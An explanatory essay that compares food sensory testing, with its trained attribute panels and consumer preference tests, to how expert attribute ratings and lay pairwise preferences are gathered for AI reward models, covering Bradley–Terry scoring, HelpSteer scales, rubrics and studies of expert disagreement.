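# Expert attribute ratings and lay overall preference in AI alignment data

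## Two questions that need different judges

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. Those judgments can address what an answer is like (how long, accurate and complete it is) or whether people like it. Food and product testers put these two questions to different people. For a new peanut butter, a small trained group reports how salty or sticky it is, a large group of ordinary buyers reports how much they enjoy it, and a statistical model links the two sets of answers. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to, relies on a formula named after two statisticians who worked on taste tests, but it has mostly not adopted their field's practice of asking different people the two questions.

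Suppose a patient writes to a chatbot about a cough that won't go away. A physician rates the reply four out of five for accuracy but two for completeness, because it leaves out a warning sign that should send the patient to a clinic. The patient compares the reply with a second one and prefers the first because it is short and calm. Both can be right because they are judging different things. The physician scored two attributes, which are properties that a person judges separately from the rest. The patient expressed an overall preference, which is a single judgment of which answer they like better, all things considered.

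*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' and laypeople's ratings of the same AI answers. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 each answered 30 medical questions from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Five physicians rated all 90 answers on accuracy, completeness and three other properties. Ten laypeople rated the same answers on trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily a reader could act on them. The physicians' ratings differed between models, with ChatGPT highest on accuracy and completeness, while the laypeople rated all three favourably, with little difference between them. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that physicians scored higher tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, but for Gemini, physicians' accuracy scores rose with lay trust. There were few raters and the two groups rated different properties, so the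 gap could come from the people or from the properties they rated.

The choice of judge can matter even when the wording of the question stays the same. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three oncologists and 20 cancer patients rated the empathy of the same GPT-4 and physician replies on a five-point scale. For messages about treatment decisions, the oncologists found the chatbot more empathetic, while the patients gave the physicians a median of 4 and the chatbot a 2. The judges agreed in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026), where three physiotherapists and most of 224 survey participants preferred the same ChatGPT answer to a human one. But that survey used a single question, and the ChatGPT answer was about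 290 words long, compared with 55 for the human one.

### How a choice becomes a score

In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), researchers in Australia showed 275 people two summaries of the same medical consultation, one by an AI system and one by a clinician, and asked which they would prefer to receive. The AI's summary was the choice of 195 participants (70.9%). AI developers collect large numbers of choices in this form, though this survey was not part of training a model.

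*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes how preference data is usually collected. A person sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Before training, the developer usually drops the grading and records only which response was chosen and which was rejected. If the person also rated single responses, say from 1 to 5, those ratings tend to stay in the file as side information. Because the choice is relative, the chosen response can be wrong as long as the other one is worse.

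From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, r, as the response's score. The Bradley–Terry formula ties the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose the AI's summary scores 0.89 higher than the clinician's. Then exp(-0.89) is about 0.41, and 1 divided by 1.41 is about 0.71, which is the share of participants who picked the AI's summary. Adding ten to both scores wouldn't change the result, because it depends only on the gap between them. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of two gives 88%.

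Training reverses this calculation, inferring scores from votes. The reward model starts with more or less arbitrary scores. For each pair, the developer calculates the probability that the current scores give to the person's choice, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise it (formally, to lower its negative logarithm). A vote for A widens the gap between the scores and a vote for B narrows it, with larger adjustments for votes that the current scores made unlikely. With 195 votes for A and 80 for B, the adjustments balance when the gap equals the natural logarithm of 195/80, or 0.89. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so whatever influenced the votes also influences the chatbot's responses.

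The number 0.89 does not show why people voted as they did. In the Australian survey, 61.8% also found the AI's summary more empathetic or patient-centred, but the formula does not include that. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the design of the voting screen among the factors that a reward model has to combine into one score.

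Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the late 1920s in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest to sensory testing, where people have no scale for measuring a taste but can say which of two samples they prefer. In the 1952 version, each item has a positive "worth" π, and item i beats item j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Setting r to the logarithm of π gives the formula above.

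In a small example from the 1952 paper, two tasters judged roast pork from hogs on three diets. Each taster compared every pair of diets five times. For one taster the diets won 1, 7 and 7 comparisons; for the other they won 7, 5 and 3. The pooled counts are 8, 12 and 10, which make the diets look much alike. Bradley attributed the large overall effect in the data to the tasters' disagreement, which the pooled counts don't show. A reward model that learns one score per response from many annotators' votes averages in the same way.

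Bradley's 1982 review allowed the response to a pair to be either a preference or an ordering on an attribute such as sweetness, and used the word "preference" for both. Because the arithmetic is the same, no one can tell from the fitted scores alone whether people answered "which is sweeter?" or "which do you like better?" Researchers therefore need to be careful about which question they ask.

### Whom food testers ask

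Lawless (2013), in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis*, sorts sensory testing methods into three families, one for each question a food company tends to have about a product.

Difference tests show whether people can tell two products apart. In the triangle test, a taster gets three coded samples, two of them identical, and has to pick the odd one out. The pick is right or wrong regardless of the taster's opinion of the products. A guess is right a third of the time, so 50 tasters who were all guessing would make about 17 correct picks on average. The usual 5% significance threshold requires at least 23.

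Descriptive analysis establishes how products differ. A panel of typically 8 to 12 people trains in a shared vocabulary and scale, then rates the strength of each attribute. Lawless's sample ballot for peanut butter lists 19 attributes, from visible oil to mouthcoating, but has no line for whether the panelist enjoyed it.

Affective tests establish whether a product's attributes matter to the people who buy it. They need at least 100 regular users of that kind of product, who rate their liking on a scale or choose which of two samples they prefer. A patient choosing between two summaries is taking an affective test, and so is anyone who votes for whichever of two chatbot answers they like better.

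The field's central dogma, according to Lawless, is that the method must fit the objective, so "we do not ask the wrong questions of the wrong panel". Descriptive panelists need a normal sense of taste and a willingness to train, whether or not they buy the product, while consumers must use the product regularly but don't have their palates tested. Trained panelists therefore never report whether they like the sample. They serve as measuring instruments, and after long practice they may notice differences that no shopper would.

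The rule against asking consumers about attributes is less strict. Testers do ask, but very carefully, and only about simple attributes that people can recognise without help. Sweetness is usually fine, but astringency isn't, because most people need examples before they know what the word means.

Lawless was writing about food, so applying the rule to chatbot answers is an inference, though it seems reasonable for some attributes. An ordinary user can see that an answer is long or curt. Factual accuracy looks more like astringency, and may be even harder to judge, since a short training session won't supply the necessary medical knowledge. Completeness poses a different problem because the word can cover two questions. The oncologists in the study by Bai and colleagues looked for clinically significant omissions and rated 97.6% of the chatbot's replies on treatment decisions as fully complete.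 The patients looked at whether a reply had dealt with everything in the message, and rated 64.7% of the same replies as at least moderately complete, against 88.1% for the physicians' replies. The two groups used different scales, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but a dataset could record either set of ratings as "completeness".

### Three roles behind the word "expert"

Discussions of AI data often contrast "experts" with "users" without distinguishing trained panels from domain experts. A trained panel is a small group whose members use a shared vocabulary and scale to report how strong each attribute is, never whether they like the item. A domain expert, such as a winemaker or a physician, has deep knowledge of a field and judges quality by that field's standards. A lay user uses the product or AI system but has no special training in judging it.

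Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, distinguished small panels that detect differences or enforce a factory's standards, large untrained panels that state preferences, and a very small number of official graders who assign an absolute score under government grading standards. The graders are domain experts in the sense used here, but they score an item's overall quality rather than measuring one attribute or reporting how much they like it.

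Knowing a field well doesn't make people agree the way members of a calibrated panel do. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared chatbot and physician answers to questions about medication. Its beginner, advanced and expert evaluators agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better (0.943 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement on whether an answer contained factual errors was only 0.486. The expert found errors in 55.7% of the chatbot's answers, while the advanced evaluator found them in 32.9%. A sensory laboratory would give panelists more training if their ratings differed this much.

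Experts' preferences can also vary with seniority. Eye doctors in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) compared case write-ups by AMIE, a medical AI system, with write-ups by a human doctor, without knowing which was which. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred AMIE's in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%. The overall figure of 52.7% therefore depends on how many doctors of each grade took part, and summarizing it as "experts slightly prefer the AI" would leave out the differences between grades.

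Few AI studies use anything like a trained panel, but *What Users Cannot See* (2026) comes fairly close. Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 emotional-support replies using a fixed set of categories, such as soothing, reframing and endorsing. They did not know which experimental condition had produced each reply.

Much commercial data comes from paid annotators, who fit none of the three roles. They work from pages of instructions, as a panelist might, but they answer the consumer's question, which response is better overall, on behalf of a user. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes teams of full-time annotators at the major AI companies and proposes gathering votes from end users instead, though it concedes that users have no obligation to judge consistently.

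| Kind of alignment data | Who usually supplies it | Who would supply it under Lawless's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise votes | Paid annotators; lay users on public voting sites and in product tests | Lay users |
| Attribute scores | Paid annotators, often alongside their votes; domain experts in specialist studies | A trained panel, with domain knowledge where the attribute needs it |
| Rubrics (written lists of criteria for grading a response) | Domain experts | Domain experts to write the criteria, a trained panel to apply them |

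The last column is an inference that extends a rule about food to AI. Lawless has no equivalent of a rubric. When the same annotator supplies both votes and attribute scores, their general impression of the answer can influence every score, which psychologists call the halo effect.

Using a rubric also requires deciding how much each criterion should count. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI-written search summaries against physicians' rubrics for medical questions. The summaries earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. If accuracy counts double, the combined score is 43%; if completeness counts double, it is 32%. Bradley had the same problem with food grades in 1953. He wanted to estimate the weights statistically, but he needed grades that didn't already depend on somebody's weights, and he saw no way to get them without circular reasoning.

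Lay preferences offer one way to weight the attributes that experts rate. If a trained panel rates the attributes and other people say what they like, a statistician can estimate how much each attribute affects liking, so no grader has to choose the weights in advance. For peanut butter, those weights are nearly sufficient, because people buy it to enjoy it. But patients want a medical answer to be correct as well as pleasant, and they often can't tell what it left out, so weights estimated from their votes may put completeness close to zero. A developer with both sets of judgments still has to decide how expert ratings should relate to user preferences.

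## How a trained panel measures attributes

If one taster scores a peanut butter 9 out of 15 for saltiness and another scores it 5, it may taste saltier to the first, or they may just use the scale differently. In descriptive analysis, tasters train to use the scale the same way before any of their scores count.

Heymann, King and Hopfer, in *Classical Descriptive Analysis*, trace trained-panel measurement to the Flavor Profile, which Jean Caul and coworkers developed around 1950 while studying how monosodium glutamate affects the flavour of food. Panelists and a leader discussed each product until they agreed on a description, using shared terms and a scale without numbers. This gave one group result per product, so nobody could calculate how much the panelists had differed. In 1974 Herbert Stone, Joel Sidel and others published quantitative descriptive analysis. Their panelists still settled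 the vocabulary together, but then each of them scored the products alone, several times, by marking a line. Sidel, Bleibaum and Tao (2018), in *Quantitative Descriptive Analysis*, list the use of individual data instead of consensus opinion among the ideas the method introduced.

### Building the panel and its vocabulary

The leader looks for recruits who can describe what they perceive and will speak up in a group. Leaders disagree about how much to test candidates before training. Lisa Beck, a consultant quoted in *What is Sensory Evaluation* (Ervin, 2023), has candidates taste a range of sweetness levels to check that they notice small differences. Heymann and colleagues do little screening beyond checks such as a colour-blindness test when colour matters. In more than 30 years, they have found that nearly anyone who is motivated can become a reliable panelist. They also cite a study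 in which screening seemed to make panels worse, perhaps because people lost interest before training began.

Panel leaders often find experts such as wine judges, coffee tasters and dairy judges harder to train than novices, and the attempt can frustrate both the expert and the leader. This is probably because experts arrive with their own vocabulary and a habit of judging quality, and have to set both aside.

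At the first session, the leader serves two or three samples that are as different as possible. Each panelist silently lists words for the differences, then reads the list aloud while the leader groups the words on a board. This takes about an hour in all. In later sessions, the leader serves samples that are more alike, until the panel has tasted the whole set. Some panels learn a ready-made list of words instead, which usually takes longer. Heymann and colleagues compare this to learning a language as an adult.

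The panel then has to shorten its list of words. Synonyms are easy to merge. It drops "yummy" because the word describes enjoyment, and "complexity" because nobody could make a sample that demonstrates it. Lawless also excludes "creaminess", which combines several sensations, and Ali Schultz, who manages sensory testing at New Belgium Brewing, told Ervin that her panelists would never call a beer "pillowy". It is harder to decide on words that only a few panelists use but that seem to pick up a real difference. Heymann and colleagues keep one or two of these for the sake of harmony, and they add a line labelled "Other" to the score sheet. Without it, a panelist who notices something the sheet doesn't cover may record it under an unrelated attribute, a problem known as dumping.

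Each word the panel keeps gets a reference standard, usually a physical sample that shows what the word means. In one of Heymann's wine panels, most panelists smelled blackberry jam in a red wine, but one insisted on violets. When the leader brought in a sample of each, that panelist realized that the smell they had been calling violets was blackberry jam. Another panel agreed that a wine smelled "woody". When the leader brought in wine with oak chips in it, the panelists discovered that some of them had meant oak and others had meant the debris on a forest floor. They replaced "woody" with "oak" and "mushroom".

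Finding a good standard can take several attempts. For the apple smell in a set of Chardonnays, the panel leader prepared nine candidates and asked panelists how closely each matched the smell they had in mind, from 1 for an exact match to 9 for no relation. Chopped Granny Smith in wine matched best, with a median of 1.5, while apple baby food in wine scored 4.5. Schultz's panelists learn to name isoamyl acetate, which smells like banana candy, because the smell of real bananas changes as they ripen. Heymann and colleagues use a purely verbal definition only as a last resort. They used one for a fecal off-odour in chocolate milk after the panelists smelled the real reference once and decided not to smell it again.

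The scale also has to be defined. The leader labels the ends of each line, for instance "no sweetness" and "extremely strong sweetness", and some methods also fix points in between, so that a 2% sugar solution always counts as a 2. Panelists then have to identify every reference standard from coded samples. They also score some of the products, usually three times each, so the leader can check whether they repeat their own scores, tell the products apart and roughly agree with one another. Anyone who consistently scores too high or too low gets more practice. At New Belgium, attribute training lasts a year.

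The panel starts producing data only after training. Panelists sit in separate booths and score samples labeled with random three-digit codes, in varying orders and normally in three replicates. About six samples is a sensible limit for a tasting session. Heymann and colleagues cite several comparisons in which different panels produced very consistent results, even though their leaders had trained them differently.

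### Separating products from panelists

Even a good panel's scores vary. The products differ, some panelists score everything high, some respond to a particular product differently from their colleagues, and nobody repeats a score exactly. The standard technique, analysis of variance, splits the variation into these parts:

score = overall mean + product + panelist + (product × panelist) + leftover error

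The panelist term is harmless. If one person scores every peanut butter two points saltier than everyone else does, the gaps between products stay the same, and the analysis removes the extra two points. The product × panelist term, called the interaction, is more serious because it is large when panelists disagree about how the products differ.

Lawless treats the products as fixed, because the company wants to know about these particular peanut butters. He treats the panelists as random, meaning that they stand in for all the people who might have served on the panel. The test is therefore whether a difference between products is large compared with the panelists' disagreement about it:

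F = (mean square for product) / (mean square for product × panelist)

A mean square is the sum of the squared deviations due to one source, divided by the number of independent comparisons behind it.

Suppose four panelists score two peanut butters, A and B, twice each for saltiness, and their two scores for the same sample always differ by one point. On average they find A two points saltier. If two panelists put the gap at one point and two put it at three, the mean square for product is 16 and the interaction mean square is 1.33. F, the ratio of the two, is 12, which passes the usual 5% threshold of about 10.1. If instead two panelists find A six points saltier and two find B two points saltier, the average gap and the mean square for product stay the same, but the interaction mean square rises to 21.3 and F drops to 0.75.

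An analyst who divided by the leftover error instead would get 32 in both cases and conclude that A is saltier. In the second case, the 32 would show only that the four panelists repeat their own ratings reliably. Replacing one of the two who found A saltier with another taster who finds B two points saltier would reduce the average gap to zero.

The algebra leads to the same choice of denominator. With n panelists and r replicates, the expected mean squares are:

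product: error variance + r × (interaction variance) + n × r × (variance among the products' true means)

product × panelist: error variance + r × (interaction variance)

If the products are truly alike, the last term in the first line is zero, the two lines are equal, and F should be close to 1. Only a real difference between products systematically raises F.

### The HelpSteer scales as a score sheet

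Nvidia's HelpSteer resembles a sensory score sheet fairly closely, which few AI datasets do. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built it to record why a response is good, because a model trained only on preferences can learn to favour longer responses just because they are longer. Their annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on five scales.

Some of these scales are descriptive. They record how much of something a response has, and a higher number isn't necessarily better. Others are evaluative, so a higher number means a better response by definition. Wang and colleagues don't sort their scales this way, so the last two columns below are inferred from the sensory rules.

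| Scale | What 0 and 4 stand for | Kind | Would it pass a panel leader's screening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Missed what the user wanted; extremely helpful | Evaluative | No. It is an overall verdict |
| Correctness | Completely wrong; accurate with nothing necessary missing | Evaluative | No. It combines accuracy and completeness |
| Coherence | Incomprehensible; perfectly clear and consistent | Evaluative | No. It combines clarity, contradiction, repetition and style |
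| Complexity | Language a child can follow; an expert's vocabulary | Descriptive | Yes, if it covers only language |
| Verbosity | As concise as possible; very long, wordy or detailed | Descriptive | Probably, after separating wordiness from detail |

HelpSteer's correctness scale combines accuracy and completeness. The physician who gave a reply four out of five for accuracy and two for completeness would have to give it a single correctness score, and a developer reading that score couldn't tell a false statement from a missing warning. The guidelines for the next version, printed in full in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), partly fix this by adding separate checkboxes for incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information and failure to correct a false premise.

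"Complexity" is one of the words that Heymann and colleagues discourage, but HelpSteer's guidelines narrow it to vocabulary and sentence structure, for which a trainer could easily write sample texts. Verbosity is harder to define. The guidelines instruct annotators to judge length against what the user would expect, so two responses of equal length can get different scores, although *ORBIT* (2026), which uses the HelpSteer data to steer models, calls verbosity a descriptive length scale. The guidelines also give a very long response the top score whether its length comes from repetition or useful detail. A panel leader would want two scales, one for length and one for words that add nothing.

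The roughly 200 contractors who annotated HelpSteer passed an English assessment and took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. They also received five example prompts, each with two or three scored responses. One example task was to summarize a passage on blue light in two sentences, and a response that only copied the opening sentence got 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence. These examples are the nearest thing in HelpSteer to reference standards. But each one illustrates five scales at once, and all three responses to the blue-light prompt score 4 for coherence, so an annotator can't learn from them what a 2 for coherence looks like. A closer equivalent would be several versions of one answer, with the same facts and tone but increasing padding, to teach verbosity alone.

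The design also limits what can be learned from the scores. In the first HelpSteer, a single annotator rated each response, so a low score could come from a poor response or a harsh annotator. HelpSteer2 used at least three annotators per response, but it drew them from a pool of about 1,000 people who rarely rated the same set of samples. On a taste panel, every panelist normally scores every product, so the analysis can separate differences between panelists from differences between products.

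### Agreement after training, and after filtering

HelpSteer2 reports annotator agreement using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large gaps between ratings more than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level expected by chance. In the initial collection, the descriptive scales were not easier to agree on: agreement was 0.342 for verbosity and 0.293 for complexity, compared with 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.472 for correctness. Agreement was lowest for coherence, at 0.169.

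Agreement may have varied between scales partly because the responses differed more on some attributes than on others. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every item deserves the same score, because raters have few real differences to agree on. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026) reports an extreme case. Experts judged whether simulated patients kept to their script, and their measured agreement was close to zero because they had marked almost every reply as adherent. In HelpSteer2, coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4, and the five scales rank in almost the same order by spread of scores as by agreement. The figures therefore don't show whether helpfulness or verbosity is easier to judge. Raters might agree more on verbosity if they had proper reference standards, though nobody seems to have tried this.

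Agreement on helpfulness later rose to 0.791 and on verbosity to 0.548. Some of the gain came from clearer guidelines, for example on whether annotators should consider earlier turns of a conversation when rating coherence. Much of the rest came from removing data. The vendor dropped annotators who often disagreed with others, collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three closest together. Wang and colleagues then discarded responses whose helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart. In total, they excluded about half of all annotations.

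The effect of filtering is easier to see in a companion dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators compared two responses on a scale from −3 to 3. Raw agreement was 0.489. Keeping the three closest votes on each task and dropping tasks where even those were more than two points apart raised agreement to 0.843 without changing any votes. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which still span four points, so the task is dropped. A successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was built partly with specialist annotators and reports agreement of 0.890 after similar filtering. It records which response the annotator preferred and why, but doesn't include the five attribute scales.

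Panel leaders sometimes dismiss panelists too, but they test agreement before the real scoring starts, and they don't drop a product, such as a peanut butter, because the panel found it hard to describe. Filtering preference data by agreement removes the responses people disagree about, so the reward model is trained without examples of that disagreement.

### Rubrics that experts write

Rubric writers follow rules similar to a panel leader's. *PRBench* (2025), a collection of expert rubrics for finance and law, requires each criterion to test one thing, overlap with no other criterion and include all the information a grader needs. Instructions in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reject "the response must be accurate" as vague. They also split a criterion that George Washington was the first US president and served two terms into two criteria.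 HelpSteer's correctness scale would break both rules, because it is vague and covers more than one thing.

A rubric criterion of this kind can be descriptive. A grader can check whether an answer "states that a cough lasting over three weeks needs a doctor's attention" without liking or disliking the answer. The value judgment is in the criterion's weight, which in *PRBench* is a whole number from −10 to 10, excluding zero. Unlike a panel's attribute, the criterion applies to one prompt and records only whether something is present, so it can't describe how two answers to different questions compare in tone or length.

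Rubric writers also work in a different order from a panel. *RubricBench* (2026) has them draft criteria from the prompt before they see any responses. This keeps them from tailoring the list to a favourite response, but they can miss a difference that nobody expected. A taste panel starts from the samples because it is looking for whatever distinguishes them.

Some criteria are hard to turn into simple checks. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which tests how well models handle Saudi dialect, labels each criterion as either having a right answer or needing judgment, such as whether the language sounds natural. In *HelpBench* (2026), which grades advice on privacy, safety and security, an AI grader's scores had a correlation with the researchers' own of 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on how the response delivered its advice, even after the researchers had repeatedly reworded the delivery criteria.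 Developers still use broad criteria such as helpfulness and safety, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), although a score on the whole response may hide which part of it succeeded or failed.

*PRBench* reports 93.9% agreement between experts on whether its rubric criteria are valid. This is only weak evidence that experts would agree when using the rubric, because two experts could accept every criterion and still grade the same response differently.

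### How far experts agree without a panel's training

The lowest agreement among the 2026 studies comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate eight aspects of safety and quality in 360 responses to invented mental health messages. The responses came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below 0.40, a common minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm and least on ADHD.

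The psychiatrists had shared instructions and what the paper calls a calibrated rubric, but they may not have practised on reference examples until their scores converged, as panelists do. Some of their disagreement also looks like a difference in severity, since the gap between raters reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale. A taste panel's analysis of variance would assign a constant gap like that to the panelist term, where it is harmless. Subtracting each psychiatrist's average score would probably remove some of the disagreement, but not disagreement about which response is better.

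Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, studied long answers to computer science questions. Five experts, four of them with doctorates, read three AI-written reports per question and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Two experts judged each of the 600 pairs of reports, and they agreed on 55.0%. This rate is less low than it seems, because each pair had three possible outcomes and the experts counted as disagreeing if one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Several of the six systems were also similar in quality, and agreement was much higher among three that differed clearly in quality. Still, the experts seemed to want different things. One expert's preferences followed that expert's own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

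Finance professionals split in a similar way. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) showed 8 to 11 of them three AI-written answers to each of 101 business questions. One answer won more than 60% of the votes on only 25 questions, and the highest share was 80%. The paper calls these participants semi-experts because their experience was relevant but didn't always match the question.

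An expert's scores for the same work can also change over time. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, worked with nine experts who had scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged and the rest had moved by one point. These percentages are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been tiny, but a panel leader would want to know about drift of this size before attributing a one-point gap between two experts to their different philosophies.

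Narrower questions seem to improve agreement. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read 1,048 clinical notes and agreed in 90.4% of cases on whether a note held enough information for a diagnosis. The notes weren't AI output, and a yes-or-no answer is easier to match than a score out of five, so this result isn't directly comparable with the study by Jafari and colleagues. A closer comparison comes from Hwang and colleagues, whose automatic score for how fully a report covered its topic matched experts' overall preferences on 25.0% of pairs and the same experts' explicit ratings of coverage on 58.3%. When experts and the AI grader checked citations for the same set of claims, instead of each choosing their own, agreement rose to 69% on one citation measure and 75% on the other. These last two comparisons are between people and a model, so they are only indirect evidence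 about agreement among experts, but they suggest that some apparent disagreement comes from people answering different questions.

### Which disagreements training should remove

Jafari and colleagues object to treating expert disagreement as error. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches, which differed in whether safety, keeping the person engaged or cultural context came first. The average of their scores may match nobody's clinical judgment. Lin and colleagues likewise argue that differences between experts often reflect legitimate diversity, and Ling and colleagues say the same of some of their split votes.

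The objection is reasonable, but interviews held after scoring can't show how much of the disagreement these approaches caused. Lin and colleagues found that experts' stated criteria are a poor guide to their scores. They adjusted a model to imitate each expert, first using only the expert's background, then adding the criteria the expert claimed to apply. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts had explained their criteria in writing only after scoring, so some of the explanations may have been rationalizations.

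Training a descriptive panel also removes less than the objection assumes. The panelist who smelled violets was using a different name for the smell of blackberry jam, so nothing was lost when the reference standard cleared that up. The panel had been using "woody" for two different smells, and it kept both by giving each its own name. Neither change required anyone to change their mind about whether the wine was good.

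The same approach might work for a reply to someone with suicidal thoughts. Psychiatrists could record whether the reply asks about immediate danger, whether it gives a crisis line and how strongly it directs the person to seek help, instead of rating it for "safety". Example replies could define the points on the scale for how strongly it directs them. Three psychiatrists with different approaches might well agree on all of this, although no study here has tested it. The method would not work for every attribute. Jafari and colleagues point out that warmth is hard to reduce to a measurable quality, and clinicians might reasonably disagree about whether a reply has it. A panel can also agree on a description that leaves out something important, especially if the leader persuades a lone dissenter to drop a useful word.

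The disagreement that remains after such training is about value. Two psychiatrists may agree that a reply is highly directive, but one may think this protects the patient while the other thinks it will end the conversation. Their quality scores should reflect that difference, and a dataset can preserve it by recording each psychiatrist's score separately.

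## How the liking of ordinary users is measured

A trained panel measures a product's attributes, while ordinary users report how much they like it. Users either give each product a liking score, called a hedonic rating, or try two products and choose the one they prefer.

### The nine-point scale and the paired test

The standard liking scale comes from the US Army. Lim's *Hedonic scaling* (2011) recounts that work on it began in 1947 at the Quartermaster Food and Container Institute for the Armed Forces because comparing foods in pairs was cumbersome. Comparing every pair among ten foods takes 45 comparisons, whereas rating each food takes only ten ratings. The scale runs from 1 ("dislike extremely") to 9 ("like extremely"), with 5 for "neither like nor dislike". Moving outward from 5 in either direction, the labels between are "slightly", "moderately" and "very much".

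Psychologists at the University of Chicago, who began studying the labels in 1951, found that people didn't perceive the steps between them as equal. By the time they published, the scale was already so popular that nobody revised it. Unequal steps make averages questionable, but most researchers average the ratings anyway. People also tend to avoid the two end points, which leaves about seven usable points and makes it hard to separate products that everyone likes a lot. Lim also warns against comparing one person's ratings with another's, since a 7 may not mean the same amount of pleasure to both. The scale works better for its original purpose of finding out which of several foods people like more.

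In a paired preference test, each person tries both products and picks one, and the tester varies which product comes first. The tester then has to rule out the possibility that people were in effect tossing a coin. Lawless gives the usual formula, shown here with an optional correction for the fact that votes come in whole numbers:

(winner's share − 0.5 − 1/(2N)) / (0.5/√N) ≥ 1.96

N is the number of people, and 1.96 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level when either product could have won. With 100 people, 0.5/√N is 0.05, so the winner's share must be at least 0.5 + 0.005 + 1.96 × 0.05, or 0.603, which takes 61 votes. With 400 people, 0.5/√N is 0.025, and the required share falls to just over 0.55, or 221 votes. Quadrupling the number of people roughly halves the margin a product needs.

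Even a product that most people prefer can miss the threshold. If 60% of all buyers prefer A, it will get the 61 votes it needs in a test with 100 people a little less than half the time, and the 221 it needs in a test with 400 people about 98% of the time. A missed threshold is therefore poor evidence that people like two products equally. The *Standard Guide for Two-Sample Acceptance and Preference Testing With Consumers* (2015), published by the industrial standards organization ASTM, warns against treating it as proof of equality and recommends 200 to 500 people for a test meant to show equality.

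Most testers make people choose between two products, because a "no preference" option complicates the analysis. Suppose 52 of 100 people choose A, 32 choose B and 16 have no preference. If the tester drops the 16, A has 52 of 84 votes, which is just enough for statistical significance. If the tester splits them evenly between A and B, A has 60 of 100, which is one vote too few.

A choice between two products also doesn't show how much people like either one. Someone who prefers A to B may like both or dislike both. ASTM therefore treats liking and preference as separate measures that can give different results, and advises researchers not to use the words interchangeably.

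### Whose liking counts

ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2014), the international standard for liking tests held under controlled conditions, defines a consumer as someone who uses the product and is neither an expert nor a trained assessor. How often the person uses the product matters too. Lawless writes that someone who eats cold cereal once a year probably shouldn't be in a cereal test. ASTM rules out trained panelists and the company's own staff, who may be biased toward their product.

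Ordinary consumers who take part in tests too often can become something like trained panelists. ISO calls this "consumer professionalizing" and recommends waiting at least three months before the same person tests the same product again. Many paid annotators judge AI responses every working day, so by this standard they would stop counting as consumers almost immediately.

Liking tests need far more people than a descriptive panel because consumers may disagree, and the tester wants to know how preferences vary across a whole population. ISO requires at least 60 people, or at least 100 if the laboratory can't calculate the number it needs. If the tester plans to analyse groups whose preferences may differ separately, such as younger and older buyers, each group needs at least 60 people.

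There is some dispute about exactly how many people a liking test needs. Mammasse and Schlich (2014), in *Adequate number of consumers in a liking test*, give the usual recommendation as 50 to 100, provided the test isn't meant to identify consumer segments. *How Many Consumers Are Needed for Hedonic Measurement of Overall Liking* removed people from the data of completed tests and checked when the results changed. In one analysis, 40 people were enough to show that five products were not all liked equally, but determining which products were liked more than others always took at least 90.

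A bigger sample doesn't fix a badly chosen one. If a peanut butter maker surveyed a thousand people who never eat peanut butter, the average rating would be very precise but of little use.

### Too much, too little or just about right

Manufacturers can't tell from a low liking score what to change, so they often use a just-about-right scale, on which people judge whether a product has too little of an attribute, too much, or about the right amount. A trained panel scores how intense the attribute is, whereas people using this scale compare the product with what they would like, so two people who taste the same amount of salt can give opposite answers.

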